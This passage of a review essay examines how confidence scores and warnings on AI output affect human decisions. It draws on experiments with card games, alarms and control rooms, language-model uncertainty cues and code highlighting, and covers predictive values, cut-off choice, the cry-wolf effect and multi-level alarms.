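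Guo and colleagues estimated ACIV from the same dataset, but with a broader group of participants. The table combines the two analyses. Pairs of groups without a violation count as 0 in the average alignment error. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Task | ACIV | Actual reduction in squared error | Reduction / ACIV | Average alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% | 0.00006 |
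| Paintings | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% | 0.00045 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% | 0.0038 |
| Incomes | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% | 0.0090 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that ACIV predicts how much people improve across these tasks, but the cities task doesn't fit that pattern. People improved more on cities than on incomes, although the AI had more to add on incomes.

Alignment seems to explain the difference. Across the four tasks, people improved more relative to ACIV when the AI was better aligned with them. But four tasks are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways. The ratio of improvement to ACIV is also rough, because ACIV assumes that people's first judgements have already been put to their best use. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez warn that their comparison doesn't show that better alignment would improve decisions within a single task.

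### A card game that varied alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this in a later experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. In each of 24 rounds, they saw 21 of the cards, guessed, saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, and could then change their guess. They learned the right answer after each round.

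The AI was calibrated by design. For each confidence it could show, half the piles had more red cards than that number implied and half had fewer, by the same amount. The researchers changed its alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In one group, the visible cards made each pile look closer to the AI's number than it was. In a second group, the visible cards made each pile look further from that number, and in a third they were a fair sample of the pile. A fourth group saw cards chosen as in the first, but its AI was recalibrated for each level of the participants' confidence. The researchers used 302 of the 703 participants only to collect data for this recalibration.

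| Visible cards | AI | Maximum alignment error | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the AI's number | Original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Further from the AI's number | Original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Fair sample | Original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Closer to the AI's number | Recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The worst-aligned of the three groups with the original AI had the best ECE, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have ranked that group first.

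The researchers measured how often people's final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. People in the two better-aligned groups corrected a wrong first guess more often than those in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. However, the AI sometimes misled people in the better-aligned groups when their first guess was right.

The 15 points probably overstate the effect of alignment, because the choice of visible cards also changed how often the AI repeated people's mistakes. In the worst-aligned group, misleading cards moved people's guesses towards the AI's number, so the AI often agreed with their wrong guesses and gave them no reason to reconsider. The theorem also can't explain such a large difference, since the best rational rule performed almost equally well in every group.

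Recalibration is a cleaner test because both groups saw cards chosen in the same way, but it improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. The researchers excluded 61 of the 401 people in the main comparison for unusual answers to test questions, and the task was a card game, which has little in common with checking a long document.

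Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn from. In the card game, a person with four levels of confidence and an AI with twelve could face 48 combinations, each of which might need its own rule. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that with perfect alignment, the person needs to learn only one cut-off for each level of their confidence, or four in all. In simulations based on the card game and the four earlier tasks, a program that assumed perfect alignment could learn faster even when the assumption was somewhat wrong. The program always found out the right answer afterwards, which people often don't.

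### Finding out what people know before release

In the simplest test, a developer can ask a few typical users to review a sample of outputs without the signal, then compare how well each signal identifies the errors among the outputs they accepted. This doesn't require measuring confidence, and it would have been enough to choose Signal 2 over Signal 1.

Calibrating within levels of confidence takes more data. The developer has to ask people how confident they are before showing them the AI's score, then estimate how often the outcome occurs for each combination of human and AI confidence. For the card game, the researchers used about 6,200 judgements to fill 20 such groups. Developers rarely know the true probability of an outcome, but the researchers knew the exact share of red cards in every pile, so they didn't need to estimate it from individual draws.

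Existing data on how long people take to answer a question, or how much their answers differ, might provide a substitute. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared both measures with the uncertainty of 30 open-weight language models. On multiple-choice questions, the models' uncertainty generally correlated weakly to moderately with people's. On open-ended questions there was almost no correlation, so a developer can't assume that people will be unsure whenever the model is.

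A probe of a model's internal activations worked better. For Gemma 2 9B, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with how much people's answers differed, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on the model's output. Such a probe could help a developer find questions that divide people, but it wouldn't show which individuals are unsure. Moore and colleagues use "alignment" to mean similarity between human and AI uncertainty. An AI that is unsure about the same questions as its users may add little to what they know.

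People's confidence can also change once they start using the AI. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. The group that had seen probabilities understating the AI's accuracy became less extreme in their own judgements, and their calibration error (the calibration term of the Brier score) fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. It hardly changed in the groups that had seen well-calibrated probabilities or only the AI's verdicts. If using an AI changes how often people are right when they say they are "90% sure", a score calibrated to their confidence before release will become outdated.

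A system could instead ask for the person's opinion each time. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an expert proposes a set of possible answers, and the AI removes unlikely ones and adds others the expert may have missed. The method adjusts its cut-offs as the expert's behaviour changes. Asking for an opinion suits a radiologist who has to form one anyway, but someone skimming a chatbot's answer might find it quicker to look up the facts than to state their own view.

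## When should a score trigger a warning, and what do false alarms cost?

Many interfaces hide the risk score and show a warning only when it passes a cut-off. Once a developer has chosen the cut-off, the detector operates at a single point on its ROC curve, so its performance there matters more to readers than AUROC, which averages over all possible cut-offs.

Performance at that point depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the detector in the running example flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, whatever the AI's error rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of warnings that mark real errors, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged answers that are right.

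| Share of answers wrong | Warnings per 1,000 answers | PPV | NPV | Saving from checking every flagged answer, compared with checking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 47% | 97.6% | 630 |
| 2% | 114 | 14% | 99.5% | 46 |
| 0.2% | 101 | 1.6% | 99.96% | −85 |

The AUROC is 0.85 in every row. In the last row, a reader who checks every flagged answer makes about 100 checks to find one or two errors, and would do better to ignore the warnings. With these costs, following the warnings is worthwhile only if more than 1.4% of answers are wrong, and above 33% the reader should check everything. If a developer improves the AI but keeps the same detector, a larger share of the warnings will be false. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, six out of seven warnings will be false.

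*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) describes why developers and users can judge the same detector differently. An imaginary cargo scanner catches 90% of explosives and falsely flags only 5% of harmless items, which pleases its developer. But if 1% of items contain explosives, only 15% of its alarms are real, and its operators may stop believing them. Cazares suggests sending flagged items through a second, more expensive scanner. In the example, the second scanner clears 475 of the 500 false alarms and wrongly clears 2 of the 90 real ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms are real. A developer could similarly run a slower automatic check on flagged AI answers before showing anyone a warning.

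### Choosing the cut-off

Flagging an answer is worthwhile if the expected saving from catching an error exceeds the expected waste from a needless check. Let *r* be the share of answers that are wrong, *C* the cost of a check and *L* the loss from an error. Let *k* be the likelihood ratio of a score, meaning how many times more common that score is among wrong answers than among right ones. The developer should flag answers with that score if

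*r* × *k* × (*L* − *C*) > (1 − *r*) × *C*

or equivalently

*k* > ((1 − *r*) / *r*) × (*C* / (*L* − *C*))

In the running example, *C* / (*L* − *C*) is 1/9. The cut-off for *k* is therefore 1 when 10% of answers are wrong, 5.4 when 2% are, and 55 when 0.2% are. The detector is eight times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, which is enough in the first two cases but not in the third.

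The developer can move the cut-off if the flags come from a score with many possible values. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, 2.12 standard deviations apart. One cut-off then gives the 80% and 10% used earlier. The table instead shows the best cut-off for each error rate.

| Share of answers wrong | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Warnings per 1,000 answers | PPV | Saving |
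|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 14% | 215 | 40% | 640 |
| 2% | 60% | 3.1% | 43 | 28% | 78 |
| 0.2% | 20% | 0.16% | 2 | 21% | 2 |

When errors are very rare, a stricter cut-off stops the warnings from doing harm but can't make them valuable. Even at the best cut-offs, most warnings are false, because an error is ten times as bad as a check. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a developer has set the cut-off badly.

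A developer with a calibrated risk score can skip the formula and flag everything that scores above the action threshold, here 10%. But the score needs recalibrating if the error rate changes.

### Acting on warnings and trusting silence

These calculations assume that readers check every flagged answer and no others. Psychologists and engineers have studied whether people respond to alarms this way in cockpits, factories and control rooms.

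Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that people place two kinds of trust in a warning system. Compliance means acting when a warning appears. Reliance on silence means not acting when none appears. (Meyer called the second simply "reliance".)

Someone looking at a warning needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the probability that a flagged answer is actually wrong. Errors the detector missed elsewhere are irrelevant to this decision. If the answer is unflagged, they need the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that it is correct, and past false alarms are irrelevant.

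People don't follow this logic exactly. In Meyer's experiment, students sorted items in a simulated production task with a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment, especially when the warning was built into the display they were judging.

### The cry-wolf effect

People tend to respond slowly, or not at all, to warnings that are usually false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two experiments from 1995 that measured it. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues used alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and most participants responded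 to a larger share of alarms when more of them were real. About 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

Responding to 75% of alarms because 75% are real is called probability matching. Someone who does this but can't tell real alarms from false ones will be right only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they respond to every alarm. In the running example, a reader who checked a random 47% of the flagged answers would save 296 units, compared with 630 if they checked them all.

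Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of predictive values. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. An alarm flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. Participants practised with feedback, then saw the alarm's true figures. They could send a container back for reworking or let it pass, but couldn't inspect it.

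In the second half of the experiment, participants obeyed about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and almost all of them when 70% or more were. When fewer alarms were real, participants used different strategies, though their averages looked like probability matching, which means obeying alarms about as often as they are real. Of the 35 people for whom half the alarms or fewer were real, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 16 obeyed some, and 3 obeyed nearly all.

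Ignoring the alarms was often correct. Reworking a good container and missing a faulty one both lost two points, so acting on an alarm made sense only if it had more than a 50% chance of being real. Participants whose alarms were real 10% or 30% of the time should have ignored all of them. The cry-wolf effect is a mistake only when the PPV, the share of alarms that are real, is above the person's threshold for acting. For example, a reader would be making this mistake by ignoring a warning with a 47% chance of being right when checking takes little effort. The experiment offers little evidence about that mistake, because nearly everyone obeyed the alarms that were clearly worth obeying.

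### When people can check

A reader who sees a warning beside an AI answer can usually check the answer before deciding whether to trust it. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let another 80 students inspect a container before deciding, which took about eight seconds away from their arithmetic task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were real, participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%.

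Participants probably checked too much. They could earn roughly one point from arithmetic in eight seconds, but when 10% of alarms were real, a check gained only about 0.4 points on average compared with ignoring the alarm. A check gained just as little when 90% were real, because obeying without checking would be wrong only 10% of the time. But in that condition people most often skipped the check and obeyed. They seemed more willing to risk a needless repair than a missed fault, although both lost the same number of points.

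People made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% of the alarms were real, but on only 82% when 70% were real, because they checked alarms less often when they were more believable.

In a third experiment with 60 people, slowing each check to about 14 seconds only slightly reduced how often people checked. Adding another task in a fourth experiment, also with 60 people, had a larger effect. Participants ignored most alarms when 10% were real and obeyed most without checking when 70% were real. How busy people are may therefore matter more than how long each check takes.

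*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every 10-point rise in PPV, the share of alarms that people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. Below a PPV of roughly 70%, people checked more alarms than they obeyed without checking. Only three publications had data on checking, so the 70% figure is rough.

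### False alarms can make people distrust silence

In the first chemical-plant experiment, people almost completely trusted the system when it gave no alarm, whether half or nine-tenths of its alarms were false. When people could check the containers, they reacted strongly to missed faults, checking almost none of the unflagged containers at an NPV of 98% but about 40% at an NPV of 93%. Manzey and colleagues took their results as support for two separate kinds of trust. However, they changed both predictive values at once by changing the number of faulty containers, so the experiments weren't designed to separate their effects.

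Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler separated the two in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. They showed 60 students a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and asked whether it contained a 3. Before each grid, a red cue predicted a 3 or a green cue predicted none. For some participants, the green cues were always 90% accurate, while the red cues were either 75% or 95% accurate. For others, the red cues stayed at 90% and the green ones varied. The researchers measured how much each cue changed people's willingness to report a 3, compared with trials without cues.

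The accuracy of the green cues didn't affect how people responded to red ones. But when red cues were 75% accurate, people made no detectable use of the green ones, although these were right 90% of the time. When red cues were 95% accurate, people used the green ones. False alarms had therefore reduced trust in the green cues, while misses hadn't reduced trust in the red ones. Schuler reports that Dixon and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 2007 with aids that made only one kind of error.

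Participants in the digit experiment saw a cue on every trial and learned the right answer afterwards, so false alarms and misses were equally visible. This counts against one proposed explanation, that false alarms are easier to notice. Perhaps people are more afraid of missing something, and stop trusting the absence of a warning at any sign that the system is unreliable, but the experiment didn't test this.

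False alarms therefore do harm in a second way. In the running example, a reader who stopped trusting answers without a warning and checked 100 of them at random would find two or three errors, spending 100 units to save about 24.

### A stricter cut-off can catch more errors

An error goes uncaught if the detector misses it or if the reader ignores the warning. Lowering the cut-off means the detector misses fewer errors, but it can also lead the reader to ignore more warnings. We can treat signals C, B and D from earlier as strict, medium and lenient cut-offs on a single score. They are equally valuable to a reader who checks every flagged answer, but not to one who matches probabilities.

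| Cut-off | Wrong / right answers flagged | PPV | Saving if the reader checks every flagged answer | Saving with probability matching | Errors caught with probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 72 / 18 | 80% | 630 | 504 | 58 |
| Medium | 80 / 90 | 47% | 630 | 296 | 38 |
| Lenient | 98 / 252 | 28% | 630 | 176 | 27 |

The lenient cut-off flags nearly every error, yet the reader catches fewer than half as many errors as with the strict one. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) found a similar reversal with real people. They compared four alarm systems. The one with a strict cut-off and a single kind of alarm missed more faults than the others, but the person and the system together missed the fewest.

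However, student pilots did better with a lenient cut-off in two experiments that Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. The pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that might come too close. The simple on–off alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft for one group of 12 pilots, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms for another 12. The second group kept the cursor on target more accurately and was much better at telling dangerous aircraft from harmless ones, scoring 3.4 against 1.9 on d′, a standard measure of this ability.

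The two findings may be compatible. Lowering the pilots' cut-off reduced the PPV only from 78% to 72%, because about half the aircraft were dangerous. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems that watch for rare events, where most alerts would be false. They also couldn't fully explain why the improvement was so large.

The best cut-off therefore depends on how people will respond to warnings, as well as on error rates and the consequences of misses and false alarms. Someone with time to check may investigate nearly every warning, as in the second chemical-plant experiment, and benefit from a lenient cut-off, while a busier reader may need a strict one.

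### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Designers often quote a rule from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be worth using. According to Schuler, they combined 35 results from 20 studies and fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to its benefit. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%, below which people did worse with the aid than without it. But reliability explained only 41% of the variation, so individual aids could fall well above or below the line.

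Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly. This measure was misleading for the detector at the start of this section, which is 90% reliable when 0.2% of answers are wrong, even though obeying it loses 85 units. By contrast, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags all 100 errors and 400 of the right answers is only 60% reliable, but someone who checked its flags would save 500 units.

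Experiments also show that the kind of error matters. In the 2007 study by Dixon and colleagues, two aids were both 60% reliable, but one made only false alarms and the other only misses. People with the false-alarm aid did worse on their other task than people with the miss-prone aid or no aid.

An aid can also be more than 70% accurate and bring no benefit. The less accurate cues in the digit experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler were right about 81% of the time overall, but participants with some practice did no better with them than without. They would have done better by simply following the cues. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people also made poor use of a much more accurate aid, even though it estimated its certainty each time.

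Schuler points out that the 70% in the 2007 review is close to the PPV at which people switch from checking alarms to obeying them, and suggests that people therefore check appropriately. But the match may be a coincidence, because the 70% is a reliability, and a detector's reliability can differ widely from its PPV. In the running example, the reliability is 89% and the PPV is 47%.

### Are more levels of warning better?

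A developer can use several cut-offs instead of one, for example to show amber for a possible error and red for a probable one. Human-factors researchers call this a likelihood alarm.

Sorkin and colleagues tested a warning with four levels in 1988. According to Schuler, six students completed about 8,000 trials while also doing a tracking task, and the extra levels helped only when the tracking task was difficult.

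*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) reports a larger benefit from an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey. Participants who saw a single kind of alarm, which was real 43% of the time, responded to about 70% of alarms. Other participants saw the same alerts divided into alarms that were 88% likely to be real and warnings that were 29% likely to be real. They responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings.

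In a new experiment with 44 students, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk added another level. Each system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, and participants couldn't inspect anything. The last two columns below are calculated from the PPVs and response rates. The "expected" column assumes that people couldn't tell real alerts from false ones at the same level.

| System | Alerts that people responded to | Expected wrong decisions | Fewest possible |
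|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert (43% real) | 38 of 68 | 35 | 29 |
| Red (88%) and yellow (29%) | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 22 | 17 |
| Red (88%), amber (50%) and yellow (18%) | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 18 | 17 |

The researchers found the same order in people's actual errors. Adding amber led to significantly fewer wrong decisions, even though it couldn't have helped an ideal user. People lost the same number of points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so an ideal user would have responded to red, ignored yellow and been indifferent to amber. Real people benefited because they responded to fewer yellow alerts. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults didn't change significantly.

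The researchers suspected that participants had reduced the system to two levels by treating yellow as no alarm. If so, a single alarm with a stricter cut-off should work just as well. The later experiment by Zirk and colleagues supports this. Both the strict single alarm and the system with the extra level helped people tell faulty containers from good ones better than a lenient single alarm did, but only the strict alarm also reduced missed faults.

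Wickens and Colcombe found that adding an amber alert didn't improve pilots' detection of dangerous aircraft, and in the first experiment it made their steering worse.

An extra warning level is useful only if it changes what the reader does. Suppose a developer used the strict and lenient cut-offs above to create three levels. Red would mark 90 answers, 80% of them wrong, and amber would mark 260, 10% of them wrong. Only 2 of the 650 unmarked answers would be wrong. Amber adds nothing for a reader whose threshold is 10%, the same as amber's error rate.

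Extra warning levels do help if readers have different thresholds. In the earlier comparison of signals C and D, the lenient cut-off was worth more when a check costs 0.5 units, so a reader in that position should check both colours. The strict cut-off was worth more when a check costs 2 units, so that reader should check only red. One reader may also need both levels, because time for checking is scarcer on a busy day. This could be why the extra levels helped Sorkin's participants only when their other task was hard.

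### From control rooms to AI answers

The arithmetic of error rates applies unchanged to AI output. The behavioural findings are less certain to carry over, partly because the chemical-plant participants knew much more about their alarms than most AI users do. They had 100 practice trials with feedback and then saw the true figures. A chatbot user may never learn what share of its warnings are real, so their response may depend more on the few warnings they happened to check.

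In the first chemical-plant experiment, an alarm was the only clue about a container. Someone who sees a warning beside an AI answer can also judge whether the answer is plausible. This might help them ignore false alarms while heeding real ones, but it could also lead them to dismiss real warnings when an answer is fluent and convincing.

Language model errors may also be more common than serious faults in a power plant. In the tests described earlier, two recent models got about 7% and 15% of questions wrong. An ordinary detector's warnings could therefore be believable on hard questions, but on easy questions, where the model is nearly always right, most of its warnings might be false alarms.

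Methods for scoring language models also often flag different answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared three methods on questions answered by Qwen2.5-32B. One measured how much the meaning of repeated answers varied, and another asked the model whether its answer was true. If these two methods each flagged the riskiest 100 of 1,000 answers, they would share only about 15, compared with 10 by chance. The other two pairs of methods would share about 24 and 37. Readers who have learned how far to trust answers that one detector doesn't flag may therefore have to start again if the developer replaces it. The low overlap doesn't show which method is wrong, since each might catch different errors.

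Chen and colleagues also argue that most of these methods measure a model's consistency, so they miss errors that the model repeats confidently. If every sampled answer contains the same popular misconception, a detector based on agreement won't give a warning. Lowering its cut-off won't help much, because the error gets about the same score as a well-known fact. A detector could therefore have a high NPV on a general test even if, on some topics, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

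## Do uncertainty cues on language-model answers help their readers?

A warning on a long answer may not tell its reader which claims to check. Suppose a chatbot's answer about a medicine makes ten claims, each with an independent 2% risk of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is about 18%, which is above the 10% action threshold in the running example. But looking up all ten claims would cost 10 units and prevent an average loss of only 2. A cue that singled out one claim with a 15% risk would justify looking it up, because that costs 1 unit and prevents an average loss of 1.5.

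Free text also makes errors harder to define. A translation can be clumsy without being wrong, and a program can pass seven of its ten tests. The wording itself conveys confidence, even if the developer adds no confidence score. For example, "the dose is 50 mg" sounds surer than "the dose may be about 50 mg".

A model's own probabilities are also harder to use. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, explain that a model divides its probability among all the ways of phrasing an answer. If it puts 90% on one meaning but splits this evenly between "doctor" and "physician", each word gets only 45%, even though the model has little doubt about the fact. In tests on open models, the probability of the chosen option predicted correctness fairly well on multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote out their answers to the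 same questions, the average probability of their words generally didn't predict correctness well.

A developer could withhold doubtful answers instead of marking them, but this can discard many good ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which using a well-calibrated score to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. A developer could also show a general notice that the AI can make mistakes, which Villavicencio and colleagues describe as ubiquitous on the major platforms. This notice is identical on every answer, so it has the same weakness as signal A.

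### What researchers test

*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) audited 40 papers on error-prediction methods for language models, all motivated at least partly by improving human decisions. Sixteen report expected calibration error (ECE), and many of those calculate it from fewer than 5,000 outputs, so few that the choice of bins can easily change the result. Only one paper also used a smoothed version that needs no bins, and the two versions ranked some methods differently.

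Tests with people are rare. Among the first 37 papers in the audit's appendix, 16 report AUROC, but only two report a test with people. In one of those two, annotators accepted or rejected a model's answers.

The audit also covers the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used. Seventeen test question answering or common-sense reasoning, and 15 have a fixed set of possible answers. By contrast, only 6.3% of the requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were factual questions. Devic and colleagues then applied three basic tests of realism:

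- Does the benchmark relate to a real task for which someone might want a language model's help? Six of the 22 do.
- Do its questions resemble what people would really ask? Five of those six pass.
- Do people find the questions difficult or time-consuming? Nine of the 22 pass.

Only Natural Questions and NQ-Open, which both use real Google searches, pass all three tests. No benchmark passes a fourth test, which requires that a bad decision could do harm.

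Some of these verdicts are debatable. The audit rejects TriviaQA on the grounds that people need trivia answers only in contests, where they can't use a chatbot, but people also look up trivia out of curiosity. A more lenient audit would accept a few more benchmarks without widening the range of tasks much. The paper also overstates the 2023 theorem on human-alignment, citing it as proof that calibrated models are always suboptimal for people, when it shows only that they are suboptimal in some situations.

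Devic and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that simple benchmarks and technical metrics are groundwork, so realistic tests can come later. They reply that a young field can settle on the wrong goal. They cite work on explaining AI decisions, where researchers turned to human experiments only after several studies had found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. The warning is fair, but simple tests are still useful. A score that can't separate right answers from wrong ones on trivia probably won't do so on medical advice, so simple tests can rule out bad methods before anyone recruits participants.

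The second objection is that human studies cost too much and would slow progress. Devic and colleagues reply that deploying a bad system costs more, citing the software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis. The tool performed poorly in hospitals, partly because conditions there differed from those in its training data, and clinicians tried to minimise its role. But testing it on data from new hospitals could have revealed its poor predictions without a human study. The example is therefore a better argument for testing on realistic data. Such tests are also lacking, since only 10 of the 19 papers on trained methods tested them on data unlike the training data.

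A better reply, from the paper's recommendations, is that researchers don't need a human study for every method if a few studies can establish which metrics predict how much people benefit. Other researchers could then keep using automatic metrics, with more reason to trust them. Studies of this kind found that ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, agreed with human judgements, and that BLEU, an automatic score for translations, sometimes didn't.

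### Confidence in words

Like percentages, words such as "probably" can serve as labels. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychological studies into a table of 115 expressions and the average probability people attach to each. "Impossible" has a value of 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include such expressions in their answers, then used the table to convert the expressions into scores.

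These scores show how well someone who reads the words in their ordinary sense could tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the score was worse than chance.

Part of the problem is that models use expressions of uncertainty differently from people. "Possible", for instance, often signals less doubt in a model's answer than in a person's. Duan and colleagues therefore estimated new values for these expressions from each model's record of right and wrong answers. With these values, a single answer's wording predicted errors about as well as methods that compare several sampled answers.

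Unlike the relabelling of percentages described earlier, this can also improve AUROC, because the new values can change which of two expressions counts as more confident. But readers see only the words, so they would benefit only if a developer replaced the model's expressions with ones that people interpret correctly. Duan and colleagues didn't test such replacements on readers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge a model's confidence from its prose. They showed 301 Americans questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants never saw the model's internal confidence. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

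When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the answers' accuracy. Compared with the models' internal confidence, their estimates matched the true accuracy less closely and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers call these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap, respectively.

In a second experiment, explanations came in three lengths and opened with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the words matched the model's internal confidence. But longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the added length did not improve accuracy. A developer could therefore raise trust without reducing errors by making answers longer.

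The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the range of model confidence roughly evenly, which included many doubtful answers, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better answers might reasonably have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain the effects of wording and length, but those effects may be smaller for experts, because most participants knew too little to answer the multiple-choice questions alone and had to rely mostly on the prose. The gaps also describe what people believed, and someone with a more accurate belief may still not check the answer.

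### One score, a diagram or shaded words

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues ran an early experiment with numerical scores. They gave 181 people a multiple-choice exam with answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. Some participants saw confidence scores from a simple prompt, others saw scores from a model trained to predict errors, and a control group saw random numbers.

People followed the AI more often when the trained score was high and less often when it was low, but generally didn't adjust to the random numbers. Average accuracy was about the same with each kind of score, and the people who did worst improved the most. The training had improved both calibration and discrimination, so it's unclear which improvement people responded to. The researchers call the study preliminary, and their comparison used only 20 people for each kind of score.

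Those scores described whole answers. In the medical-question experiment mentioned at the start, Villavicencio and colleagues compared a whole-answer score with two finer cues, the diagram of reasoning steps and the shaded words. Each cue was shown to a separate group of 48 people, and another 48 saw no cue. Everyone answered eight yes/no questions, and the AI got four of them right.

The diagram showed a main claim linked to arguments for and against it. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without cues, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking outside sources.

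People with the diagram searched less, but their searches were better targeted. They searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the group without cues showed no significant difference. In principle, someone who skips needless searches can save time without missing more errors.

The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Final accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

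One reason may be that checking didn't reliably produce the right answer. Even a perfect cue can't help someone who can't correct the error it points to. One participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence got only half of the questions right.

The experiment also can't show whether a more accurate cue would have helped more. The researchers used common scoring methods without measuring how well the scores predicted errors, and they left any overconfidence in the scores uncorrected to reflect current practice. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so the cues might work differently with newer models, which make fewer mistakes.

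### Marking code

Programmers and translators often correct AI output as part of their job, so researchers can see whether people change the passages a signal marks. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer was likely to edit.

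These two signals can highlight very different parts of the code. A model may give a variable name a low probability just because many names would work. In one task, the solution added an unwanted "0" to every result. The low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", while the only part likely to be edited was the "0".

To find the likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct each solution, then marked the tokens that at least four of them changed. They set the cut-offs so that each method highlighted about 200 characters across the three tasks.

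| | No marks | Low-probability tokens marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked tokens that people edited | – | 26% | 65% |
| The same tokens, edited by people who saw no marks | – | 23% | 47% |

The last row is the closest to an offline score. People who saw no marks edited 21% of all tokens, 23% of the low-probability tokens, and 47% of the tokens in the other set. Low probability was therefore hardly better than choosing tokens at random.

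The signal with the better offline score also helped programmers more. They finished significantly faster with likely edits marked than with low-probability tokens marked, and the difference would probably have been larger without the time limit. With likely edits marked, they also added significantly fewer characters than with no marks. The differences in tests passed weren't statistically significant. One programmer said there were so many low-probability highlights that they became "noise, so I completely ignored it", much like the operators who stop responding to false alarms.

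However, the likely edits were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general version on records of programmers' edits, but that version would have to predict corrections to code nobody had fixed yet.

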